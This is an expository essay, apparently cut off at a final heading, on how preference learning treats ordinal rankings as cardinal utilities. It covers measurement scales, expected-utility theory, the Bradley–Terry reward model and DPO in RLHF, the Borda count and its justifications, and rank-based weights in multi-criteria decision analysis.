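# Treating Rank Position as Cardinal Value in Preference Learning

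## Rankings, utilities and the numbers that preference learning needs

Preference learning infers what people value from the choices they make. The data are usually orderings. Voters rank candidates, survey respondents rank policies, and annotators pick the better of two answers from a language model. A ranking shows which option someone prefers, but not by how much. Many methods nevertheless give each position a number and add the numbers up, as if position measured strength of preference. Voting rules did this long before computers existed, and the same step is now used in training AI systems, which requires a numerical objective derived from comparisons that contain no numbers.

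A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for someone. Suppose Maya and Tom are considering the same three flats, A, B and C. Maya's utilities for them are 10, 9 and 0, and Tom's are 10, 1 and 0. Both rank A first, B second and C last, but Maya would hardly mind getting B instead of A, while Tom would lose nine tenths of A's utility. If only A and B are vacant, giving A to Tom and B to Maya yields a total utility of 19, and the reverse yields 11. Because the two rankings are identical, they give no reason to prefer either allocation. The Borda count, the best-known rule for assigning points by rank position, would score the flats 2, 1 and 0 for both people. This places B halfway between A and C, which is too low for Maya and too high for Tom.

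### What each kind of scale preserves

The two rankings are ordinal, meaning they give only an order. The utilities are cardinal values, so the differences between them are also meaningful, and one gain can be twice as large as another. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) made this kind of distinction precise by asking which changes to the numbers preserve a scale's information.

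An ordinal scale can be transformed by any strictly increasing function without losing information, because it represents only order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example of the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, which runs from 1 to 10, though equal steps along it have no physical significance. An interval scale allows only changes of the form $x' = ax + b$ with $a$ positive, which move the zero and resize the unit, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A ratio scale has a true zero, so it allows only multiplication by a positive constant, as in converting inches to centimetres. Maya's and Tom's utilities are interchangeable on an ordinal scale, because a strictly increasing function takes 10, 9, 0 to 10, 1, 0, but not on an interval scale, because no function of the form $ax + b$ does so.

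Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, turned the classification into a test. A numerical statement is meaningful if and only if its truth stays the same under every transformation that the scale permits. The claim that today's maximum temperature is 1.10 times yesterday's fails this test, because it is true for readings of 110 and 100 degrees Fahrenheit but false when the same readings are converted to 43.3 and 37.8 degrees Celsius, where the ratio is 1.15. A comparison of two averages passes if the scale is at least an interval scale. If one group's mean $m_1$ exceeds another's mean $m_2$, then transforming every value $x$ to $ax + b$, with $a$ positive, gives $am_1 + b > am_2 + b$, which is equivalent because $b$ cancels and $a$ divides out. A comparison of sums also passes when both sides have the same number of terms. With unequal numbers of terms, $b$ is added more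 times on one side and no longer cancels.

On an ordinal scale the comparison of averages breaks down. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) has one pair of outcomes with utilities 2 and 4 and another with 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first pair looks better. Raising the 5 to 10 leaves the order of all four outcomes untouched, and now the averages are 3 and 5. It helps to write the comparison out term by term:

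$$\sum_i u(a_i) - \sum_i u(b_i) = \sum_i \big[u(a_i) - u(b_i)\big]$$

Each bracket is a gain or a loss from choosing the $a$ side. An order-preserving change keeps the sign of every bracket but can alter its size. Order is therefore enough to determine the sign of the total if all the brackets are positive, but generally not if there are both gains and losses. Psychologists still argue about how strictly researchers should follow Stevens's rules in practice, but not about this algebra.

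### Where order runs out

Gains have to be weighed against losses in at least three settings: between people (as with the flats), between prompts or situations, and between uncertain outcomes.

The second arises even when only one person's preferences matter. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, imagine two language models and three prompts. Model A avoids a critical medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. Model B does slightly better on the other two, improvements worth 0.2 each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons but is far worse overall. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm using only ordinal comparisons can select the most preferred model for every possible preference and every set of feasible models. This is an identification problem, because two developers with opposite views about which model is better overall can produce exactly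 the same comparison data, and the algorithm must then return the same model to both.

The theorem concerns what ordinal methods can guarantee and does not estimate how often they go wrong. If some feasible model gave the best response to every prompt, full rankings would be enough to find it. Such a model rarely exists in practice, because one network has to handle all prompts at once.

The same problem arises for one person in one situation when outcomes are uncertain. If Maya and Tom can each choose between flat B for certain and a fair coin toss between A and C, the toss has an expected utility of 5 for each of them. Maya should therefore take B, which is worth 9 to her, while Tom, for whom B is worth 1, should toss the coin. This matters for AI systems because a system's policy is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, which makes it a gamble too.

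### Utility from choices among gambles

Gambles offer a way to measure what rankings omit. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern used them to build a cardinal scale in 1944, following an earlier suggestion by Frank Ramsey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the method with a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. The method assigns 0 to Amsterdam and 1 to Cardiff, then finds the lottery between those two that the traveller considers exactly as good as Bangkok for certain. If that lottery gives a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, Bangkok's utility is 3/4. The same procedure shows how Maya and Tom differ even though they rank the flats identically. Maya would give up flat B only for a 90% chance of A (with C otherwise), while Tom would do so for a 10% chance.

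Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed when this procedure yields a consistent scale. The person must be able to compare any two lotteries, and the comparisons must be transitive. Continuity requires that if one option ranks between two others, some lottery over those two is exactly as good as it. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never reverses the preference between them. A person whose preferences meet these conditions behaves as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. That function is unique up to the transformations $au + b$ with $a$ positive, so it gives an interval scale.

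People's preferences do not always meet these conditions. In a version of economist Maurice Allais's 1953 paradox, many people prefer \$2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of \$2,500, a 66% chance of \$2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 33% chance of \$2,500 to a 34% chance of \$2,400. The second choice removes a 66% chance of \$2,400 from both options in the first, so these preferences together violate independence, and no single utility function over amounts of money can represent both.

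Even when people are perfectly consistent, the constants $a$ and $b$ can be chosen separately for each person, so no choice that Maya makes among gambles can reveal how her unit compares with Tom's. If we multiply her utilities by ten, to 100, 90 and 0, she accepts and refuses exactly the same gambles as before. But giving A to Maya and B to Tom now totals 101, against 100 for the reverse, so the recommended allocation flips. Adding utilities across people therefore requires a further assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* says that a utilitarian sum needs a common unit, meaning the same $a$ for everybody. The zero points may differ, because each person's $b$ is added to both totals and cancels.

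Some collective questions can be answered from rankings alone. A Condorcet winner is an option on the menu (the set of options that people rank or choose from) that wins a majority against every other option in head-to-head comparisons, though some definitions also allow ties. The Marquis de Condorcet noticed in the eighteenth century that there may be no such option. If a third of a group ranks $x$ over $y$ over $z$, another third $y$ over $z$ over $x$, and the rest $z$ over $x$ over $y$, then two thirds prefer $x$ to $y$, two thirds prefer $y$ to $z$, and two thirds prefer $z$ to $x$. When a Condorcet winner exists, rankings are enough to find it, but it may not have the highest average utility. For example, two people who mildly prefer $x$ outvote one who strongly prefers $y$, even if $y$ has the higher average utility.

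### From comparisons to a trained policy

The standard way of training a language model on human preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out its steps. Annotators see a prompt $x$ and two responses, $y$ and $y'$, and mark the one they prefer. If they rank a longer list, developers often break the ranking into pairs. A reward model, a learned function $r(x,y)$ that gives each response a score, is then fitted to these judgments. The usual link between scores and judgments is the Bradley–Terry model:

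$$\Pr(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}$$

The left side is the chance that an annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$. It is 50% if the two scores are equal, about 73% if $y$ scores 1 point higher, about 88% if it scores 2 points higher, and over 99% if it scores 5 points higher. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded judgments as probable as possible.

Adding a constant to every score at a prompt doesn't change the predicted probabilities, but stretching the gaps between scores does, so the scores here are cardinal rather than merely ordinal. They are measured in log-odds, so the gap between two responses' scores is the logarithm of the odds that an annotator picks the first over the second.

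The last step trains a policy $\pi$ to earn high reward without straying far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the language model as it stood before this stage. Averaged over prompts, the policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. (Halpern and colleagues use $\beta$ for the inverse of this weight.) If the policy can take any distribution at each prompt, the best one has a closed form:

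$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, substitute this expression into the objective, which becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is largest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same closed form to do without a separate reward model, rewriting each reward gap as a gap in log-probability ratios and fitting the policy to the comparisons directly.

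Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes $Z(x)$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y' \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)}\; e^{(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))/\beta}$$

So the size of the reward difference determines how far the odds move. Suppose three responses are equally likely under the reference model, and their rewards are first Maya's numbers and then Tom's.

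| Rewards for A, B, C | Policy at β = 5 | Policy at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 0 | 51%, 42%, 7% | 73%, 27%, under 0.01% |
| 10, 1, 0 | 77%, 13%, 10% | 99.98%, 0.01%, under 0.01% |

The rewards are in the same order in both rows, but with a weak penalty one policy gives response B more than a quarter of the time and the other almost never does. Halpern and colleagues conclude that a small error in the reward model can become a large one in the policy. The order of the rewards determines the outcome only in the limit of no penalty, with a policy free to choose separately at each prompt, because all the probability then goes to the top response.

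Actual networks lack that freedom, because the same parameters produce the responses to every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a DPO run and found that 27% had a higher loss than at the start even as the overall loss fell. Training made the model fit some preferences better and others worse, and the size of the fitted gaps influences which ones it fits worse. A higher loss on a comparison does not prove that the model's response got worse.

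Those gaps may not measure anything people care about. The Bradley–Terry model reasonably assumes that people waver more between options of nearly equal value, so the frequency of a choice carries some information about the strength of the preference. Whitfill and Slocum object that this information is lost where it matters most. Nearly everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling error to the same response with one, and nearly everyone prefers accurate health information to dangerous advice. They add that typical datasets hold only one judgment per pair, which is too few to estimate a frequency. A reward model can partly compensate by pooling similar pairs, but pooling cannot distinguish between two improvements that annotators favour equally often. Both get the same gap in reward, so the closed-form policy shifts the odds against the misspelling and the dangerous advice by the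 same factor.

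## The Borda count and the assumption of equal steps

A positional scoring rule gives each option points based only on its position on each ballot. Each voter ranks all $m$ options, and a scoring vector $(s_1, s_2, \dots, s_m)$ sets the points for each place, with no place worth more than the one above it. The option with the highest total wins. Plurality voting uses the vector $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$, which counts only first places, and veto voting uses $(1, \dots, 1, 0)$, under which the option with the fewest last places wins. The Borda count uses $(m-1, m-2, \dots, 0)$, so each place is worth one point less than the place above it.

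Only the relative sizes of the steps matter, because every option's total is the sum of the same number of scores. Scores of 3, 2, 1 therefore always elect the same option as 2, 1, 0. With three options, we can rescale any scoring vector that separates first place from last to $(1, w, 0)$, which leaves only $w$ to choose.

Suppose a first place earns 1 point, a second place $w$ points and a third place none. Three voters rank A first, B second and C third, while two voters rank B first, C second and A third. A gets 3 points, B gets $2 + 3w$ and C gets $2w$. C can never win, because everyone ranks it below B, and B beats A exactly when $w$ exceeds 1/3. Plurality ($w = 0$) therefore elects A, while Borda ($w = 1/2$) elects B by 3.5 points to 3.

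If each voter's utilities run from 0 for the last choice to 1 for the first, $w$ is the utility of the middle option. Choosing A over B then raises utility by $1 - w$ for each of three voters and lowers it by 1 for each of the other two. If the three feel about B as Maya feels about her second-choice flat (0.9 on this scale), B has a total utility of 4.7 against A's 3. If they feel as Tom does (0.1), B's total is 2.3.

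### A count of pairwise wins

An option in position $k$ on a ballot stands above $m - k$ others, and $m - k$ is also its Borda score. Adding up over voters gives

$$\text{Borda}(x) = \sum_{y \neq x} N(x, y)$$

where $N(x,y)$ is the number of voters who prefer $x$ to $y$. In the five-voter election, three voters prefer A to B and three prefer A to C, so A has 6 points on the 2, 1, 0 scale. Two prefer B to A and all five prefer B to C, which gives B 7. C has 2. Dividing by the ten comparisons that each option takes part in gives 60%, 70% and 20%, the chance that a randomly chosen voter prefers the option to a randomly chosen alternative. This identity is also why a standard reward model, fitted to many people's pairwise judgments, can end up ranking responses by Borda score.

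A is the Condorcet winner and the first choice of a majority, yet it loses to B under the Borda count because B's 5–0 win over C outweighs A's two 3–2 wins. If C drops out, A wins.

### Borda's argument and Laplace's

Nicholas of Cusa proposed a count of this kind in 1435, and the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda devised it again in 1770. De Grazia (1953), in *Mathematical Derivation of an Election System*, translated Borda's memoir and criticised it. Borda argued against plurality voting with an example in which 21 electors rank three candidates. Eight rank A first, seven rank B first and six rank C first, and the 13 who prefer B or C all rank A last. A wins under plurality voting. Under Borda's points of 3, 2 and 1, C wins with 47, B has 42 and A comes last with 37.

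Borda gave two reasons for spacing the points equally. When an elector ranks A, B, C, he wrote, we have no reason to say that the elector meant to place B nearer to A than to C, so A's superiority over B should count the same as B's over C. And because all electors are equal, a given place should count the same on every ballot. De Grazia agreed that we have no reason to place B nearer to A, but he argued that having no evidence that B is nearer to one end is not evidence that B is in the middle. He added in a footnote that, with some evidence about how intensities are distributed, one could base the weights on a probability curve instead.

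Pierre-Simon Laplace had already taken a step in that direction. As Hayes (1987), in *Efficiency Comparisons of Voting Systems with Strategic Voting*, recounts, Laplace arrived at Borda's points in 1795 by asking how much merit voters attribute on average to a candidate in each place. Suppose a voter's merits for the $m$ options are independent and uniform, meaning that each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The expected merit of the $k$-th lowest is then

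$$E[U_{(k)}] = \frac{k}{m+1}$$

Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues give a short proof in *Optimal Social Choice Functions* that when the merits of $m$ options are independent uniform draws, the expected gaps between neighbours are equal. They place $m + 1$ points at random on a circle of circumference 1. The $m + 1$ arcs between neighbours all have the same distribution and add up to 1, so each has an expected length of $1/(m+1)$. Cutting the circle at one of the points and straightening it gives a line of length 1, on which the other $m$ points are independent uniform draws with the same expected gaps. For three options, the expected merits are 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, which puts the middle one halfway between the other two.

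Laplace's claim is much weaker than Borda's. It implies equal steps on average, but not for any particular voter. Once we know a voter's highest and lowest merits, the middle one is equally likely to lie anywhere between them, so a voter like Maya is as probable as a voter like Tom.

### What happens when merits are not uniform

This argument depends on the uniform distribution. If merits follow a normal distribution instead, most options are middling and a few are very good or very bad. The expected gaps between four options, from worst to best, are about 0.73, 0.59 and 0.73 standard deviations. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the best scores are 0, 0.36, 0.64 and 1, close to Borda's 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1.

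Exponential merits, where most options are mediocre and a few are excellent, move the scores further. The exponential distribution is memoryless, so if a draw exceeds a given level, the excess has the same distribution as the original draw. If the mean merit is 1, the expected gap between an option and the next one up is therefore the expected minimum of as many draws as there are options above it, which is 1 divided by their number. With four options the gaps are 1/3, 1/2 and 1, so the step from second place to first is three times the step from last to third. With three options the gaps are 1/2 and 1, which makes $w$ exactly 1/3, and the five-voter election ends in a tie.

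The table shows how the winner of that election depends on the assumed distribution. A always has 3 points.

| Distribution of merits | Best $w$ | Points for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density rising in a straight line from zero | 0.57 | 3.71 | B |
| Uniform | 0.50 | 3.50 | B |
| Normal | 0.50 | 3.50 | B |
| Density falling in a straight line to zero | 0.43 | 3.29 | B |
| Exponential | 0.33 | 3.00 | Tie |
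| Pareto, tail exponent 2 | 0.20 | 2.60 | A |

With three options, Borda's equal steps are justified for any symmetric distribution of merits with a finite mean. Every such distribution gives $w = 1/2$, because the expected middle value is the mean and the expected highest and lowest values are equally far from it. A is the better choice only if merits have a long upper tail, as in the Pareto case, where a typical first choice is far ahead of the other two.

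### The scoring vector that maximizes expected utility

Apesteguia, Ballester and Ferrer (2011), in *On the Justice of Decision Rules*, turned this reasoning into a general theorem. Their question was which option has the highest expected average utility, given everyone's rankings. Suppose that every voter's utility for every option is an independent draw from the same distribution. The answer is always the winner under a scoring rule, and the score for the $t$-th place from the bottom is

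$$v_t = \frac{E[U_{(t)}] - E[U_{(1)}]}{E[U_{(m)}] - E[U_{(1)}]}$$

Here $U_{(t)}$ is the $t$-th order statistic, the $t$-th lowest of $m$ draws. The subtraction and division only put the scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

The proof is short, and it shows where each assumption enters. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so we can estimate each voter's utility for an option separately. Since voters are independent, other people's ballots carry no information about that utility, and only the voter's own ranking matters. Since the options are independent draws from one distribution, nothing in that ranking matters except the option's position. If $n_t(x)$ of $n$ voters put $x$ in the $t$-th place from the bottom, its expected average utility is therefore

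$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{m} n_t(x)\, E[U_{(t)}]$$

Apesteguia and colleagues also link the spacing to the shape of the distribution. If the density increases, so that voters like most of the options, the best rule has larger steps near the bottom and is closer to veto voting. If the density decreases, the larger steps are near the top and the rule is closer to plurality. When voters either love or hate most options, the largest steps are in the middle.

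The best scores also depend on the aim. Apesteguia and colleagues derive an approximate rule for making the worst-off voter as well off as possible, which multiplies each $v_t$ by $E[U_{(m)}]/E[U_{(t)}]$. With three options and uniform merits, this raises $w$ from 1/2 to 3/4. Maximizing the utility of the best-off voter instead lowers $w$ to 1/4, which is enough to elect A in the five-voter election. So even when Laplace's assumptions hold, equal steps are right only if the aim is to maximize average utility.

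Boutilier and colleagues reach the result for average utility from weaker assumptions. Voters must still be independent draws from one population, but a single voter's utilities for different options may be correlated, as when someone tends to like everything. The distribution of these utilities only has to be symmetric between options, meaning that swapping the options' names doesn't change it. The best score for a place is then the expected utility of an option that a voter ranks there.

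These conditions are still strong. Drawing all voters' utilities from one distribution supplies the common unit that rankings lack, but it also assumes that no identifiable group has more at stake. If the two voters who put B first in the five-voter election care twice as much as the other three, B's total is $4 + 3w$ and B is the better choice at every $w$. Symmetry between options rules out prior knowledge about them, such as that one is dangerous and that people who rank it last may be rejecting a disaster. Together, the assumptions make every ranking equally likely for every voter, a model that Boutilier and colleagues themselves call unrealistic.

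### How well Borda finds the best option

If the model holds, equal steps perform well. Boutilier and colleagues simulated 1,000 elections for each of several sizes, with uniform utilities, and compared the total utility of the best option with that of the Borda winner. With 100 voters, the best option's total was higher by an average of 0.69% with three options and 0.36% with ten. The gap would be small under any rule, because the utilities of 100 independent voters add up to nearly the same total for every option. Even a random pick would trail the best option by only about 5% with three options and 9% with ten.

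A more informative measure is social utility efficiency, the share of the possible improvement over a random pick that a rule achieves:

$$\frac{E[\text{winner}] - E[\text{random option}]}{E[\text{best option}] - E[\text{random option}]}$$

Each term is an expected total utility. In *Comparison of Public Choice Systems*, Weber (1978) used a measure of this kind and found that Borda was much more effective than plurality with three or more candidates. With many candidates, Borda was essentially as effective as any voting system can be.

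With uniform utilities and very many voters, the totals are approximately normal, and a rule's efficiency equals the correlation between the points a voter gives an option and the utility the voter gets from it, after subtracting the voter's own average from each. With $m$ options, this correlation is $\sqrt{m/(m+1)}$ for Borda and $\sqrt{3m}/(m+1)$ for plurality. Borda therefore achieves 87% with three options and 95% with ten, while plurality achieves 75% and 50%. Borda's shortfall comes from having only rankings, since no other rule that uses rankings alone can do better in this model.

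The same method measures the loss from using the wrong spacing. With three options and exponential utilities, the best $w$ is 1/3, but Borda's 1/2 still achieves about 98% of the improvement that the best vector would. The choice of $w$ matters most in close elections, which usually involve two options of similar total utility when there are many independent voters. The five-voter election is so sensitive to $w$ partly because it is small.

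Results from real ratings are similar. Boutilier and colleagues took the eight most-rated jokes in a public dataset and used people's ratings as proxies for utilities. From 100 training elections of 100 voters each, they computed a scoring vector of 0.25, 0.15, 0.14, 0.13, 0.12, 0.11, 0.10 and 0. Its first and last steps are each ten times the size of any step in between, whereas Borda's steps are all equal. But in 406 new elections Borda did slightly better, with an average loss of 0.61% against 0.86% for the learned vector, which had overfitted its training elections. Jokes are a mild test, though, because a bad one does little harm.

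Voters who share interests are not independent, so other simulations place voters and candidates in a space of political positions and assume that people prefer candidates close to them. *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems* (Merrill, 1984) varied the number of dimensions, the correlations between them and how widely the candidates were spread. Borda performed well on social utility and at electing Condorcet winners, and plurality performed badly on both. Accurate Democracy, a website on voting reform, reproduces figures from a 1978 simulation by Chamberlin and Cohen with four candidates. When a Condorcet winner existed, Borda elected it in 83% to 97% of cases and plurality in 27% to 77%, depending on the number of voters and the model of their preferences.

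The ordering reverses in the worst case. Suppose one voter ranks A, X, Y, B and another ranks B, X, Y, A. X wins the Borda count with 4 points, against 3 each for A and B. But if both voters care almost exclusively about their first choice, X is nearly worthless to everyone. A rule's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best available average utility to the average utility of the rule's winner, and for Borda this ratio has no upper limit. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) notes that Borda's distortion is unbounded even if each voter's utilities must add up to 1, while plurality's grows in proportion to $m^2$ for $m$ candidates, the best possible for a rule without randomness. Plurality's distortion is bounded under this constraint because its winner is the first choice of at least one voter in $m$, and a first choice must be worth at least $1/m$ to that voter.

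### Measurement, estimate or tally

With three options, the Borda count gives a voter's first, second and third choices 2, 1 and 0 points. These points could measure how much the voter values each option. They could be the best estimate of those values given only the order. Or they could just count how many rivals each option beat, as a fair way of adding up ballots. Objections to the Borda count often succeed against only one of these interpretations.

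De Grazia's objection defeats the claim that Borda points measure strength of preference, and the example of Maya and Tom shows how far from the middle a second choice can be. The point gap between two options also depends on which others are in the race. If D enters and a voter ranks it between A and B, the gap between A and B grows from one point to two, although the voter feels the same about both. A measurement of how much better the voter thinks A is than B could not change for that reason.

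An estimate of the gap between A and B could change when a fourth option, D, is added. If merits are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the expected gap between neighbours among three options is 1/4. Learning that D falls between A and B raises their expected gap to 2/5, because two options with room for a third between them are probably further apart. The economist Eric Maskin's defence of the Borda count uses a similar idea. But the inference depends on D being an independent draw. If D is a near-copy of B, its position gives almost no information about the distance from A to B.

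Someone who treats the points as estimates must also defend the assumptions behind them. Evidence of skewed utilities, unequal stakes or correlated voters is a reason to change the scores or to stop using a scoring rule. De Grazia's complaint has less force here, because an estimate can be reasonable on average even if it is wrong about most individuals.

None of this applies to the points when they are used only as a tally, which involves no claim about utilities. The main support for the tally is Borda's premise that electors are equal, together with the fact that equal steps make opposite ballots cancel out. If one voter ranks A, B, C and another ranks C, B, A, they disagree about every pair, and it seems fair for their ballots to cancel. A and C get 1 point each and B gets $2w$, so the three options tie only if $w = 1/2$. A tally of whole rankings also finds compromises that plurality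 misses. The mathematician Donald Saari gives an example in which six people rank milk over wine over beer, five rank beer over wine over milk, and four rank wine over beer over milk. Milk wins under plurality although nine of the 15 people put it last. Wine wins every head-to-head comparison and also wins the Borda count, with 19 points to 14 for beer and 12 for milk.

Majority rule does count against the tally. Borda calculated that with three candidates, first-place votes guarantee victory only if they come from more than two thirds of the electors. In the five-voter election, three fifths of the voters rank A first, but B wins. Condorcet thought that a candidate who beats every rival head-to-head should win, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* finds good arguments on both sides. A fair tally can settle which option wins, but B's lead of 7 to 6 is not an amount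 of benefit that could be weighed against a gain in another decision.

Insincere ballots are a problem however the Borda count is interpreted. If two of A's three supporters in the five-voter election move B below C, B falls to 5 points and A wins with 6. Borda reportedly replied to such complaints that he meant his scheme only for honest people. The French Academy of Sciences used the method for some years, until Napoleon Bonaparte attacked it in 1800 and a committee recommended another. Hayes found in simulations that strategic voting in small, well-informed electorates could change which system performed best. Borda led when everyone voted sincerely, but plurality overtook it on one of her two measures when people voted strategically.

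## Rank-based weights and average ranks

Decision analysts face a version of Borda's problem when a choice depends on several criteria. Someone buying a home might compare price, size, location and condition. In the usual additive model, the value of option $a$ is

$$V(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, v_i(a)$$

where $v_i(a)$ runs from 0 for the worst available performance on criterion $i$ to 1 for the best. The weights $w_i$ add up to 1, and each should reflect how much the buyer cares about going from worst to best on that criterion. People find such numbers hard to give, and Roberts and Goodwin (2002), in *Weight Approximations in Multi-attribute Decision Models*, cite evidence that the answers depend heavily on how the analyst asks. Ranking the criteria is easier. Analysts therefore often ask only for a ranking and calculate the weights from it.

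### Three formulas

Three formulas are common. For the criterion in place $i$ of $N$, they are

$$w_i^{\text{sum}} = \frac{N+1-i}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} j}, \qquad w_i^{\text{reciprocal}} = \frac{1/i}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} 1/j}, \qquad w_i^{\text{centroid}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=i}^{N}\frac{1}{j}$$

With four criteria they give these weights:

| Formula | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-sum | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
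| Rank-reciprocal | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Rank-order centroid | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

Rank-sum weights have equal steps, like Borda scores, but they also assume that the last criterion is worth exactly one step. Adding a constant to every Borda score never changes the winner, but weights multiply an option's performance, so adding a constant to all of them favors options with high total performance across the criteria. With three criteria, weights in the proportions 3, 2, 1 give the last criterion a sixth of the total weight, while 2, 1, 0 would ignore it completely.

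The centroid is the average of all the weight vectors that agree with the ranking. With four criteria, these are the vectors that add up to 1 and satisfy $w_1 \ge w_2 \ge w_3 \ge w_4 \ge 0$. They fill a region with four corners:

$$(1,0,0,0),\quad (\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0,0),\quad (\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13,0),\quad (\tfrac14,\tfrac14,\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$$

Corner $j$ splits the weight equally among the top $j$ criteria. Every vector in the region is a mixture of the corners, with share $\lambda_j = j(w_j - w_{j+1})$ on corner $j$, taking $w_{N+1}$ as 0. The shares cannot be negative, because the weights never increase down the ranking, and they add up to 1 because the weights do. If all vectors in the region are equally likely, so are all ways of dividing up the shares. Each corner's share is then $1/N$ on average, so the average vector is the plain average of the corners. Criterion $i$ gets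 $1/j$ from each corner $j \ge i$ and nothing from the others. Averaging these contributions over the $N$ corners gives the centroid formula. For the first of four criteria, this is $\tfrac14(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac14) \approx 0.52$.

The choice of formula can determine which home ranks higher. Suppose one home scores 1 on the first criterion and 0 on the other three, while a second home scores 0 on the first and 1 on the others. Under rank-sum weights, the first home scores lower, 0.4 to 0.6. Under centroid weights, it scores higher, 0.52 to 0.48. The buyer's ranking is consistent with any weight from 0.25 to 1 on the first criterion, so the ranking alone doesn't determine which home is better.

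The ranking of the criteria is sometimes enough to determine which option is better. Because $V$ is linear in the weights, an option that scores higher at every corner also scores higher at every vector in between. An option therefore wins under any weights that fit the ranking if it has the higher average performance on the top criterion, on the top two, on the top three and so on. The ranking does not decide between the two homes, because the first leads by 1 to 0 on the top criterion but trails by 1/4 to 3/4 on the average of all four.

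### Hit rates and the distribution behind them

Researchers usually simulate decisions to find out which formula works best. In each round, the computer draws a random vector of "true" weights, keeps only its order, and calculates weights from that order. It then draws random performances for the options and checks whether the calculated weights select the same option as the true ones. The hit rate is the share of rounds in which they do. Barron and Barrett (1996), in *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights*, compared the three formulas and found all of them surprisingly effective, with the centroid the most accurate.

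Danielson and Ekenberg (2016), in *A Robustness Study of State-of-the-Art Surrogate Weights for MCDM*, object that this design favours the centroid. Barron and Barrett drew the true weights uniformly from all weight vectors that add up to 1, and the centroid is defined as the average of those vectors that share a given ranking. Roberts and Goodwin instead gave the most important criterion 100 points, drew the points for every other criterion uniformly between 0 and 100, and rescaled the points to add up to 1. With ten criteria and ten options, rank-sum weights had a hit rate of 87.6%, centroid weights 75.0% and reciprocal weights 62.6%.

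Danielson and Ekenberg (2014), in *Rank Ordering Methods for Multi-criteria Decisions*, had already run both kinds of simulation side by side, with two million decisions in all. Equal weights, which ignore the ranking, came far behind, and *Trade-Offs for Ordinal Ranking Methods in Multi-criteria Decisions* (2017), by the same pair, gives the figures for them. These are the hit rates for 12 criteria and 12 options:

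| Formula | True weights divide a fixed total | True weights drawn separately, then rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Centroid | 83.4% | 73.4% |
| Rank-sum | 72.9% | 87.6% |
| Rank-reciprocal | 76.8% | 63.1% |
| Equal weights | 45.7% | 58.7% |

Any use of the ranking performs better than ignoring it, but how well the formulas perform relative to each other depends on the distribution. With only three criteria and three options, the three rank-based formulas are within about two percentage points of each other in both simulations.

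Two criteria are enough to show why the distributions differ, although both seem neutral. If a person divides 100 points and every division is equally likely, the larger share is equally likely to be anything from 50 to 100. It averages 75, which is the centroid weight of 0.75. If the person instead gives the first criterion 100 points and the second a random fraction $x$ of that, the first criterion's average weight after rescaling is

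$$\int_0^1 \frac{1}{1+x}\,dx = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

The rank-sum weight, 0.67, is much closer. Roberts and Goodwin calculated the averages for up to ten criteria and found that the averages approach the rank-sum weights as the number of criteria grows. Rank-sum weights are proportional to the expected order statistics of uniform draws, and centroid weights to those of exponential draws, which is the same contrast as in Laplace's argument about merits.

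A simulation like this cannot show which distribution describes real people. The two distributions correspond to two ways of asking for weights: dividing a budget of points, or rating each criterion separately. Roberts and Goodwin cite experiments in which these procedures produced different weights. Danielson and Ekenberg responded by adding the rank-sum and reciprocal formulas. The combined formula scored 80.2% and 81.7% in the two columns above, so it was not the best in either but avoided the large drops.

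When rank-based weights miss the best option, the one they select is often nearly as good. In Roberts and Goodwin's simulation with ten criteria and ten options, the option that rank-sum weights selected was worth on average 0.25 points less than the best one, on a scale of 0 to 100. The average loss was 0.97 points for centroid weights and 2.39 for reciprocal weights.

### Comparisons with weights that people gave

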